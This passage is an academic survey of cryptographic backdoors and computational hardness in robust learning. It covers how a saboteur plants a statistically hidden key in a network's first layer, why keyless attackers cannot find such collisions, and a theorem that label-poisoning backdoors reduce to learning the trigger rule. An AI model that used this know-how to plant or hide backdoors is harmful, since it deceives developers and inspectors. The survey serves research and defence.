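The saboteur chooses the matrix and the key together:

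1. Choose a secret vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1 at random.
2. For each row, draw a very small number b from a normal distribution restricted to the range between −κ√n and κ√n.
3. Draw the row from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that its inner product with z is exactly b.

The inner product of an ordinary random row with z is typically about √n in size, but for the rows of A it is at most κ√n, where κ is roughly 2^(−n/m). Activating an input x means replacing it with x + z. This changes the first layer's output only by Az, which is almost zero, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers as before.

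Honest matrices also have vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ vectors of +1s and −1s, and for small κ each has a chance of about (0.8κ)^m of satisfying the condition in all m rows. The expected number of suitable vectors is therefore 2ⁿ(0.8κ)^m, which exceeds 1 once κ is greater than about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). The saboteur chooses one such vector in advance and builds the matrix around it.

### How well the matrix hides the key

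The saboteur's matrices are not distributed exactly like honest ones. A matrix with many suitable vectors can arise from many choices of z, so the saboteur produces it more often than honest sampling would. Each matrix's probability density is its honest density multiplied by its number of suitable vectors and divided by the average number. The two distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same number of suitable vectors.

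Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this number varies little when m is much smaller than n. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most of order √((m/n) log(n/m)). This distance is the largest advantage an inspector can have in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The later layers cannot increase it, because the saboteur trains them exactly as an honest developer would.

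A simple test comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of all the matrix's entries. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for the saboteur's, because each of the saboteur's rows has almost no component in the direction of z. The sum has a standard deviation of √(2mn), so the difference is √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. For 1,000 rows and 1,000,000 columns, the test flags backdoored matrices only about 0.9 percentage points more often than honest ones.

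This guarantee is weaker in one respect than the usual cryptographic one, because the test's advantage is not negligible. With 256 rows and 784 columns, the shift is 0.4 standard deviations, and the test can flag about 58% of backdoored matrices and 42% of honest ones. An inspector with 25 networks from the same supplier could average the results and separate the two cases by two standard deviations.

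### Why a keyless attacker cannot find such a vector

Trying every vector of +1s and −1s to find the best one takes 2ⁿ steps. The best known efficient algorithm achieves a κ of about √(m/n), far larger than the 2^(−n/m) that exhaustive search could reach. If n is 100 times m, these values are 0.1 and about 10⁻³⁰.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that doing much better than the known algorithm is as hard as solving standard lattice problems in the worst case. They show how someone could use a solver for random matrices to find short vectors in any given lattice:

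1. Start with a basis of the lattice in m dimensions, and draw n random normal vectors that are wide compared with the lattice's spacing.
2. Write these vectors in the coordinates of the basis and keep only the fractional parts. The results are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice, and form the columns of a random matrix.
3. Ask the solver for a vector of +1s and −1s that combines these columns into something very close to zero.
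4. Combine the original normal vectors with the same signs. After a small correction, the result is exactly a lattice vector, and it is shorter than the basis vectors.

Repeating these steps gives shorter and shorter lattice vectors. The correction in step 4 is small only if the solver's output is close enough to zero, so the proof requires n to be much larger than m. The proof does not cover matrices whose dimensions stay in a fixed proportion, a case Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open.

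### What the strength theorem requires

For colliding pairs, backdoor strength is the smallest output distance that an efficient keyless attacker can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest output distance between an input and its activated version. Ignoring constants and small factors, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β is the distortion of the later layers, meaning the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance. The theorem has three conditions:

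- The first layer is a compressing matrix of random normal numbers and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they never stretch or shrink a distance by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The whole-number condition is essential because anyone can solve Az = 0 in real numbers. A has more columns than rows, so nonzero real solutions exist, and standard linear algebra finds one. Vaikuntanathan notes that a version of this attack works even for someone who can only query the layer. Rounding a real solution to whole numbers gives a vector that no longer satisfies the equation.

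The bi-Lipschitz condition keeps the later layers from adding easy collisions. It excludes ordinary ReLU neurons, which output 0 for every negative value, but allows leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant such as 0.01. It also excludes any later layer that compresses its input. A network that ends in ten class scores would normally need such a layer, so the theorem covers embedding networks but not most classifiers.

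Each leaky ReLU layer with a constant of 0.01 can multiply the distortion by 100, but in large networks the exponential term 2^(n/m) outweighs this. With n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000 and 32 layers, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹, √(nm) is about 32,000, and the activations contribute a factor of at most 10⁶⁴. If the weight matrices add little distortion, the bound on the strength is still about 10²³².

The key gives a narrower power than one might expect from such a number. The definition requires only that two colliding inputs differ, and adding z changes each pixel by only one brightness level, too little for a person to notice. The key holder can make the change visible by adding 50z. This makes the output distance in the first layer 50 times as large, but the distance is still tiny if the key is strong. However, the second image is always the first plus a multiple of the same pattern, so the key holder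 cannot choose two unrelated photographs and make them collide. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger forms of control as an open question.

As with the cosine backdoor, a single activated input reveals the key by subtraction. The owner of a network could still use z to prove that they trained it. A verifier only has to run the network on the all-zero input and on z, and check that the outputs nearly match. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier without revealing the secret, would let the owner prove this more than once.

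### Experiments with planted vectors

Bogdanov and colleagues planted vectors in single-layer networks with 100 input coordinates and used three methods to look for competing vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. The first took the shortest column of the matrix, which corresponds to changing a single input coordinate. The other two came from Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*. An online algorithm chose the entries one at a time to keep the running total small, and a rounding method started from an exact real-valued solution and kept only the signs. Both ran 100 times, and the table gives the best result.

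| Rows (m) | Planted vector | Shortest column | Online search | Rounding | Best ±1 vector expected in an honest matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The middle columns give the length of the first layer's output for each vector, and smaller is better. The last column is calculated from the counting argument for vectors of +1s and −1s, not measured experimentally. It assumes the reported lengths are divided by √n, which fits the figures for the shortest column.

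With 20 rows, the planted vector is about 350 million times better than the best one the searches found. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹ in all three cases. But these planted vectors are too good to be statistically hidden. An honest matrix with 20 rows and 100 columns would contain, on average, fewer than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ vectors of +1s and −1s as good as the planted one, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognize the backdoor with near certainty.

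A statistically hidden key has to be much weaker. With 10 rows, it would still beat the searches by a factor of about 13, but with 20 rows it could be only about as good as the vector the online search found, and with 30 rows it would be worse. The experiments therefore support the claim that a very strong key may be computationally hidden even though it is not statistically hidden. This is a different claim from the theorem's, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible but have not proved it.

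The evidence that nobody can find the strong keys is also limited to small sizes and a few algorithms. LLL, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the planted vector if κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 columns and n/m = 10/3, it failed when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). A statistical test found nothing abnormal in the rows of a backdoored matrix, but it checked the entries one row at a time and was not designed to find a direction shared by all the rows.

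### The Fashion-MNIST network

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a deeper network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. The later layers use leaky ReLU, and a penalty during training keeps their distortion low. A linear classifier that uses the embeddings is about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for one that uses the pixels directly.

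To make the backdoor visible, they added a multiple of z to the images. They first reduced the images' contrast to keep every pixel within the permitted range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. Depending on κ, the embeddings of an image and its activated version could be orders of magnitude closer together than those of two ordinary images of the same class.

The network shows that the three conditions can hold in a network that learns something useful, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is about 448, so the lower bound on the strength is about 0.02 before dividing by the distortion. With 256 rows, the input would need about 2,500 coordinates for the bound to exceed 1, plus about 1,700 more for each factor of 100 in the distortion.

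A direct calculation for the first layer leads to the same conclusion. Adding a random vector of +1s and −1s to an image changes the layer's output by about 448. The best such vector for an honest matrix should change it by about 33. Brightening a single pixel by one level changes it by only about 16, so a statistically hidden key would have a strength below 1.

This comparison favors the keyless attacker, because a one-pixel change is hardly a meaningful collision. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a relative measure of strength, which divides each output distance by its input distance. This ratio is about 33/28, or 1.2, for the key and 16 for the one-pixel change. The key would therefore be better by a factor of about 14, but other searches might reduce the gap. The collisions that are orders of magnitude closer require a κ at which the backdoor is no longer statistically hidden.

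### Which weaknesses unmodified networks share

If this backdoor is statistically undetectable, most unmodified networks must also have a vector of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps close to zero. A test that tries all 2ⁿ vectors of +1s and −1s would find one that is mapped close to zero in every backdoored network. If the total variation distance between backdoored and unmodified networks is 1%, the test must also succeed on at least 99% of unmodified networks, since otherwise it would distinguish the two kinds by more than that distance allows.

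Nearly every unmodified network that meets the theorem's conditions therefore contains colliding pairs as close as those of a statistically hidden backdoor. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. Nobody holds a key to such a network, because nobody chose the vector in advance. Bogdanov and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and find it remarkable that such a natural component of machine learning has cryptographic hardness built in.

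These pairs exist with or without the backdoor. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan cite earlier work that established when random matrices have such vectors, and the counting argument gives approximately the same threshold. Counting also suggests that unmodified layers contain much closer pairs if the two inputs may differ by more than one level per pixel. According to the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, if each coordinate of the difference can be any whole number from −B to B, the best vector shrinks by a factor of roughly (2B + 1)^(n/m), while efficient search seems limited to a factor of about B√(n/m).

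For the Fashion-MNIST layer, B is 255. An unmodified layer should then contain pairs of images whose distance shrinks by a factor of over 100 million, but efficient search is expected to reach a factor of only about 450. The lattice proof does not cover these dimensions, so the evidence that nobody can find the closer pairs is weaker here. That evidence includes a result that rules out a class of local search algorithms.

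These hidden pairs cannot explain the failures found in attack experiments on ordinary networks. Those failures are large changes in output caused by small changes in input, not collisions, and gradient attacks find them easily.

Computational undetectability does not allow the same inference, because an exhaustive search is not an efficient test and may give different answers for the two kinds of network. The cosine construction is an example. The key reverses every feature of a backdoored network, but an unmodified one almost certainly has no sparse vector that does this. The following count extends that result to vectors that need not be sparse:

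1. Suppose a vector δ of length at most R reverses every feature, so that each inner product ⟨gᵢ, δ⟩ is within 0.01 of a half-integer.
2. Cover all vectors of length at most R with a fine grid of test points, spaced so that some test point's inner products all differ from those of δ by at most 0.01. Since each gᵢ has length about √d, about (300R√d)^d test points are enough.
3. All the inner products of that test point are then within 0.02 of a half-integer. For any given test point, each random gᵢ meets this condition with probability at most 0.04, so all m features do with probability at most 0.04^m.
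4. The probability that any test point works is therefore at most (300R√d)^d × 0.04^m.

With d = 10,000 and R = 20, the length of the key in the earlier example, this probability is negligible once the network has five times as many features as input coordinates. The standard method prescribes far more features, on the order of d log d/ε², where ε is the desired accuracy. Ignoring the constant, an accuracy of 0.1 requires about 920 features per coordinate. At that width, the count rules out any vector shorter than about 10¹²⁸⁰ that reverses every feature. Some limit on length is necessary because some astronomically long vectors almost certainly do reverse every feature.

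If a backdoor is computationally undetectable, the backdoored network shares with the clean one any property that an efficient test can check, such as how often moving an input a distance of 1 in a random direction changes the network's answer.

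## Learning tasks where no efficient algorithm finds a robust classifier

Computational hardness could cause the failures that gradient attacks find, though not through the colliding pairs hidden in unmodified networks. A task might have a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can find from examples. Every network that anyone could train for that task would then be fragile, even if no one had planted a backdoor. Theorists have constructed such tasks, but they have also proved a theorem that gives some reason to doubt that classifying photographs is one of them.

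### Five possible worlds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classification algorithms were vulnerable to adversarial examples. A follow-up paper added another later that year, and Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, described all five as possible worlds:

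1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but they all take too long to run.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but finding it takes far more examples than ordinary learning does.
4. An efficient robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can do so.
5. An efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples, although perhaps nobody has discovered that algorithm yet.

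Classifying uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits into two common classes belongs to World 1 if an attacker may flip a few hundred bits, because almost every string is that close to both classes. For World 3, Bubeck and colleagues cite a task from Schmidt and colleagues, who studied two normal distributions in d dimensions with centers about √d apart. One training example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but a classifier that withstands a constant-size change to every coordinate needs on the order of √d examples. The clustered data on which gradient training tends to produce a fragile network belong to World 5, because more detailed labels lead efficient training to a robust one.

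Computational hardness causes fragility only in Worlds 2 and 4.

### Algorithms that see only averages

Bubeck and colleagues proved hardness for a restricted class of algorithms, those in the statistical query model, because nobody can yet rule out every efficient algorithm for such a problem without unproven assumptions. In this model, which Michael Kearns introduced, an algorithm chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. It might learn, for example, that the top left pixel is dark in 31% of cat pictures, but it never sees individual examples. Gradient descent and logistic regression fit this model because a gradient is an average over examples. Answering T queries takes about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries with an error of 1% correspond to about 10 million examples.

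The hard task starts from two distributions on a line. Both have the same first m moments as the normal distribution, but each has almost all of its probability in narrow bumps, and the bumps of one lie between those of the other, about 1/√m away. The task also has k secret, mutually perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each secret direction, inputs of class 0 follow one distribution and inputs of class 1 follow the other. In all remaining directions, both classes are normal. The inputs resemble the Gaussian pancakes of the cosine backdoor, which also look normal except along a secret direction.

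Someone who knows the directions can check which set of bumps an input falls into. An attacker can change the result only by moving the input along most of the k directions, so this classifier withstands changes of about √(k/m). A query about averages reveals almost nothing unless it aligns with the secret directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for these directions, and each query rules out only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a learner needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even if τ is exponentially small.

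The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues added one coordinate that is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1, so a linear classifier can separate the classes using that coordinate alone. But an attacker who can move an input by more than ρ can erase this difference, leaving only the hidden directions to distinguish the classes.

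The robust classifier in this task withstands only small changes to the input. The size of these changes can be any constant, or grow almost as fast as √(log d), while the inputs have length about √d. With a million coordinates, and ignoring constants, that means changes of size roughly 4 to inputs of length 1,000. The model also excludes algorithms that work with individual examples, such as those that search for nearest neighbors or solve systems of linear equations. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for every efficient algorithm but could not prove it.

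### How many examples robust learning takes

Bubeck and colleagues also proved that a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation for fragility if a robust classifier exists. Suppose it is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A candidate with a robust error above 1% has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of making no robust errors on n random examples. With 70,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate makes none is below 1 in 10,000, so it is enough to choose a candidate that makes none. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But searching through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates would take far too long, so a task can be computationally hard even when it needs few examples.

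In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that robust learning can be done with a number of examples linear in the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. The best earlier guarantee required exponentially many examples. The algorithm draws many random samples from the training data, finds a classifier with the fewest robust errors on each, and takes a majority vote of these classifiers. Each search for a classifier may be computationally hard, and for some classes the number of searches must be exponential in the VC dimension. The theorem therefore makes World 3 less likely but does not rule out World 4.

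These results count an answer as wrong if it differs from the correct label of the original input. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) instead compared the answer with the correct label of the altered input, and found that no number of examples can then be enough in some cases. Suppose the correct label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. A learner can't tell from examples which rule is right, but the two rules disagree once an attacker flips one of the bits. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if the data can have any distribution, only trivial classes are robustly learnable in this sense, even against an attacker who flips a single bit.

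### A task built from a pseudorandom generator

Six months after the first paper, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. Take a pseudorandom generator G that turns 100 random bits into 200. Each input has 201 bits:

- **Class 0:** a 0 followed by G(s), for a random seed s.
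- **Class 1:** a 1 followed by 200 truly random bits.

The first bit is the label, so a learner quickly finds a classifier that is never wrong on ordinary inputs.

A robust classifier also exists. It ignores the first bit, compares the rest with all 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of G, and answers 0 if one of them is within 10 bit flips. The outputs are so sparse that at least 99.8% of random strings are more than 20 flips away from all of them, so an attacker with 10 flips cannot bring such a string within 10 flips of an output. The attacker also cannot move an output more than 10 flips, so the classifier still answers 0 on it.

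To defeat an efficiently learned classifier, the attacker only has to set the first bit to 0. Both classes then begin with 0, and a classifier that could still tell them apart would break the generator. Suppose an efficient learner produced a classifier that was right on 60% of these attacked inputs. Someone could use it to test whether a given string came from G:

1. Make training data by running G on random seeds and by drawing random strings.
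2. Run the learner on these data.
3. Put a 0 in front of the given string and classify it.

The classifier would answer 0 more often for outputs of G than for random strings, by 20 percentage points. If G is secure, no efficient test can distinguish the two this well, so no efficiently learned classifier does noticeably better than guessing on attacked inputs.

The attack takes almost no computation, does not depend on the classifier, and works against every classifier that an efficient learner can produce. It resembles attacks on ordinary networks, which are quick to find and often transfer, more than attacks through a planted backdoor, which nobody can find without the key. The first bit is also an extreme case of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, because it predicts the label perfectly and a small change erases it.

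In this task, efficient learners do no better than chance under attack, whereas the best robust networks still classify most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. This kind of hardness could therefore explain at most the errors those networks still make.

### Adding a trapdoor

The robust classifier for this task takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and no efficient one exists, so the task belongs to World 2. To reach World 4, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the generator's outputs easy to recognize. Their example is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which works with remainders modulo N, the product of two large primes.

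In Degwekar and colleagues' version, the generator starts from a random number and repeatedly squares it modulo N. It outputs one bit of each result, such as whether the result is odd or even, and the entire last number. Someone who knows the two prime factors of N can take square roots to work backward from the last number and check every bit. A random string of the same length almost never passes this check. Without the primes, the output looks random under a standard assumption about squares modulo N. An efficient classifier with the primes built in therefore exists, but a learner has no efficient way to find it.

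Bubeck, Lee and colleagues stated that this classifier was efficient and could withstand changes about as large as the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues corrected this. The known efficient classifier tolerates only a constant number of changed bits. A single error in the last number makes all the square roots useless, so the classifier has to try every pattern of errors. A string of 10,000 bits has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ patterns of three flips and 2.7 × 10³³ patterns of ten. Whether the primes allow a faster method is an open question in computational number theory.

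### Larger changes and weaker assumptions

Degwekar and colleagues repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits change. They also replaced the generator with a pseudorandom function, a function F with a secret key k whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. For a random x, the inputs are

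(0, Encode(x, Fₖ(x))) for class 0 and (1, Encode(x, 1 − Fₖ(x))) for class 1.

Someone with the key can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and check whether the last bit of the message equals Fₖ(x). This works even if an attacker changes an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key has to rely on the first bit, which an attacker can erase with one change.

If g is a fixed function that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than guessing, replacing Fₖ with g gives a task in World 2. This requires no cryptographic assumption, because such functions provably exist. But nobody can efficiently generate examples of the task unless g comes from a suitable one-way function.

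In both tasks, a learner cannot produce new examples, so the data may simply be too complicated. Degwekar and colleagues therefore built another task from learning parity with noise (LPN), which resembles learning with errors but uses bits. Class 0 contains every string that satisfies a fixed list of parity checks, each requiring a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can work out the checks by solving linear equations, tell the classes apart and generate any number of new examples.

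The secret is a set of sparse checks, which involve only a few bits each. For example, suppose the strings have 28,800 bits and there are 3,600 sparse checks of 19 bits each, with no bit in more than 19 checks. An attacker who flips 60 bits can change the results of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks, so at least 2,460 still hold for an altered string from class 0. For class 1, every check fails at first, because flipping all 19 of its bits reverses its parity, and at least 2,460 still fail after the attack. Counting the failures therefore identifies the correct class.

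Without the sparse checks, a learner has only dense ones, which each involve about half of the bits. A few random flips make each dense check fail about half of the time. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no other efficient method helps, although a secure version would need longer strings than this example uses.

The attack in the LPN task is random noise, which makes the task more natural than the others. But random noise barely affected the linear classifier with 10,000 weights, so the LPN task is also less like an ordinary network.

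### Hardness without cryptography

Gourdeau and colleagues showed that robust learning can be hard without any cryptographic assumption. They assumed only that some class of functions is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, called PAC learning. A PAC learner must use random labeled examples to find, with high probability, a classifier with low ordinary error. It must do this for every function in the class and every input distribution under consideration.

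The construction writes each input bit three times and adds the label as a last bit, so a 100-bit input becomes 301 bits long. Ordinary learning is then trivial because the last bit is the label. An attacker who may flip one bit can reverse the label bit, but cannot hide any of the original 100 bits, since a majority vote over the three copies of each bit recovers it.

If an efficient algorithm could learn a robust classifier for this new task, it could also learn the original class. To do so, we would convert the original examples, train the robust classifier on them, and classify a new input by tripling its bits and appending either a 0 or a 1. The appended bit is either the correct label or a single flip away from it, so a robust classifier must give the right answer in both cases.

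If one-way functions exist, then so do hard classes. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that, in this case, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn all functions that polynomial-size circuits compute. This is true even if the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may request labels for inputs of its choice. Theorists believe that hard classes are not enough to construct one-way functions, so Gourdeau and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

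### Adversarial examples that are hard to find

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks in which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. The construction starts with any task and any fragile classifier for it, and attaches a short digital signature to each input. The new classifier answers as before if the signature is valid and otherwise refuses to answer.

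An attacker who alters the input must then forge a valid signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited time could do this by trying every possible signature, and because signatures are short, the total change would still be small.

The checker also needs the public key, but under the usual definition a learner receives only examples, so Garg and colleagues generate a new key pair for every input and include the public key in the input. They protect this key with an error-correcting code, so an attacker would have to make too many changes to replace it with their own. In a separate construction, the classifier must always answer. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, but attackers with unlimited time can reduce its accuracy to about that of a coin flip.

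Garg and colleagues also proved that such a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers requires computational hardness. If efficient programs can generate the data, the gap yields a way to generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but not one that any efficient algorithm can find. Some tasks cannot have a large gap. According to Garg and colleagues, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that if the input's coordinates are independent, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of the coordinates. For such data, concentration of measure therefore does come with a practical attack.

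Ordinary image classifiers lack this kind of protection, since gradient attacks easily find their adversarial examples. The construction requires someone to sign the inputs, and natural images are unsigned.

### What would follow if photographs were such a task

Cryptographers and learning theorists designed all these tasks to be hard. Bubeck and colleagues think the most important open question for their explanation is whether natural data can be hard in the same way. This is difficult to answer partly because researchers don't agree on what the distribution of natural images looks like.

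Degwekar and colleagues approached it from the opposite direction. They proved that tasks of this kind do not merely follow from cryptography but also produce it. Suppose a task has two equally common classes and meets two conditions:

- Some classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs, whatever an attacker does within the permitted distance.
- There is one efficient attack such that every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60% of the attacked inputs.

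One-way functions then exist. The proof compares the attacked inputs from class 0 with those from class 1:

1. The robust classifier answers 1 for at least 90% of attacked inputs from class 1 and for at most 10% of those from class 0. The two distributions are therefore far apart.
2. No efficient test can separate them well, since it would serve as a learned classifier that is right more than 60% of the time.
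3. A standard theorem turns any two distributions with these properties into a one-way function, provided that an efficient program can sample from them. Roughly speaking, the function takes a class and some random numbers and generates an attacked input from them. Anyone who could invert it would learn the class.

The theorem also covers tasks that are only partly hard. For example, if the robust classifier is right on 90% of inputs, the proof still works when learned classifiers reach almost 82%.

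Some tasks of this kind nearly provide public-key encryption. A sender could encrypt a bit by generating an example of class 0 or 1 and applying an adversarial attack to it, and a receiver with the robust classifier could decrypt it. The sender must be able to generate new examples, and someone must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. The second requirement is a problem for classifying photographs, because that task comes from nature.

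If photographs met the conditions of the theorem, no network that anyone could efficiently train would be able to identify the class of an attacked photograph, though people could still see it at a glance. Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if even one-way functions arose from natural image tasks. Their optimistic interpretation is that natural tasks with a robust classifier belong to World 5 and researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

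### How strong the argument is

The theorem requires a single attack that works against every efficiently learned classifier. The artificial tasks have such an attack, but PGD computes a new perturbation for each network. Universal perturbations and transferable attacks come closer to a single attack, but experiments have demonstrated them only on particular networks. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether one-way functions would still follow if the attack could depend on the classifier. For any time limit T, a game-theoretic argument gives one attack that works against all classifiers within that limit. But this attack may take longer than T to run, so it may not yield a one-way function, which has to be easier to compute than to invert.

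Someone who believes that hardness explains fragility can therefore accept the theorem and deny that it applies to photographs. The hardness also need not be cryptographic. Gourdeau and colleagues assume only that a learner fails on some function and some distribution, which may not be enough to construct a one-way function. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) uses worst-case hardness alone to prove lower bounds for learners with limited examples and running time. Such results make hardness without cryptography more plausible, but they concern the worst case, and photographs may be a much easier case.

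Human vision is the main evidence that robust classifiers for photographs exist. Bubeck and colleagues use it to argue against World 1, and since people recognize objects quickly, it also counts against World 2. The evidence is partly circular, because the correct label of a photograph is usually whatever people see in it. It also does not exclude World 4, because it does not show that an efficient algorithm could learn a robust classifier from labeled photographs. Evolution shaped the human visual system over hundreds of millions of years, and children learn from moving scenes and from handling objects.

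The history of adversarial training is better evidence against extreme hardness. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images has risen from below 50% in 2018 to about 75%, partly because of additional training images. Such progress is impossible in the cryptographic tasks, where an efficient learner under attack can only guess, however many examples it has. If part of the task of classifying photographs is computationally hard, that part is smaller than the low accuracy in 2018 suggested. The importance of additional data also fits World 3 better than World 4.

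### Attacks that work against every defender

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks has a cryptographic counterpart. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) define a transferable attack as an efficient way to generate inputs that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary inputs and that every defender with comparable resources gets wrong unusually often. The inputs don't have to be small modifications of other inputs, so the definition covers more than adversarial examples.

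Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable task has at least one of the following:

- **A defense:** a classifier that gets few of an attacker's inputs wrong or else detects the attack.
- **A watermark:** a classifier with secret test inputs that look ordinary. Someone who takes over the classifier gets many of them wrong, while someone who trains a new one with enough resources does not.
- **A transferable attack.**

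The proof treats watermarking as a game between someone who marks a classifier and someone who tries to remove the mark. A good strategy for removing marks also gives a defense. If no such strategy exists, the task has a watermark or a transferable attack. The theorem also suggests that if a defense exists, about T² steps of computation are enough to build one against an attacker limited to T steps.

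To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues constructed a task in which a line through the center of a circle divides the points on the circle into two classes. Half of the data are plain points with their labels, and the other half are encrypted points with encrypted labels. The encryption is fully homomorphic, which means anyone can run a program on an encrypted point without decrypting it and obtain the encrypted result.

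The attacker learns approximately where the line is, chooses a point very close to it and encrypts it. The defender's line is also slightly off, so the defender is most likely to misclassify points this close to the true line. The encryption keeps the defender from noticing that these points are unusual. For example, if the attacker's classifier has 1% error, a defender with roughly the square of the attacker's resources might reach 0.1% error on ordinary data. That defender would still misclassify about 5% of the attacker's inputs, more than the 2% the definition allows.

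As with the theorem by Degwekar and colleagues, the converse also holds. Any task with a transferable attack yields two distributions that are far apart but that no efficient test can distinguish. Ordinary inputs and attack inputs must differ, because a good classifier makes few errors on ordinary inputs and many on attack inputs. However, tasks with a moderate VC dimension always have a defense, even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

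Two such distributions are normally enough to build a pseudorandom generator, but Głuch and colleagues warn that they may not be enough here, because generating the samples requires access to the learning task itself. For photographs, that would mean photographing real scenes, which no short program can replace.

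## Whether ordinary training can produce a cryptographically hidden weakness

The cryptographic backdoors described so far all depend on a saboteur who controls the random numbers or the finished network. Ordinary training has no saboteur, so any weakness hidden behind a computationally hard problem would have to come from the data, the random numbers or the way training combines them.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training labels cannot carry one kind of secret into a network. The theorem concerns planted backdoors, but its reasoning is also relevant to weaknesses that arise by accident.

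### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko calls the rule that decides which inputs activate a backdoor the verifier, V. It outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. V might check for a certain word, but it can also check for a writing style, which allows endlessly many triggers. In that case, blocking known triggers achieves little because the attacker can always produce another, so the defender needs to reconstruct V.

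A poisoning attacker labels m inputs according to V and trains a model to misbehave only on the triggers. Suppose the backdoor fails to fire on at most 5% of new triggers and fires on at most 5% of other inputs. The attacker's procedure is then also a way to learn V:

1. Take m labeled examples (x, V(x)).
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them.
3. To predict V for a new input, give it to the trained model and see whether the backdoor fires.

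The prediction is wrong at most 5% of the time, because the backdoor is wrong no more often than that. None of the steps requires the attacker's secret, since V affects the training only through the labels.

It follows that if poisoning can install V, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it, so no efficient poisoning attack can install a V that no efficient algorithm can learn. Basing V on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it. Otherwise the key influences the weights only through the labels, and the same proof applies.

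### What the theorem assumes

The defender needs labeled examples, including triggers, from the same distribution as the attacker's. In practice, the triggers come from deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or from investigating a past attack. An attacker can make triggers so rare that neither method finds any. Kaneko therefore proves only that reconstruction is no harder than installation once the defender has the examples.

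The defender must also know the training procedure and have the weights. The main restriction on the attacker is that V may affect training only through the labels. The attacker may choose a distribution in which triggers are common, but the backdoor must work on inputs from that distribution. The theorem does not cover attackers who use the secret to craft special training inputs, tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights or connect the model to an outside program. The cryptographic backdoors in the literature all use one of these methods.

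### Experiments on four language models

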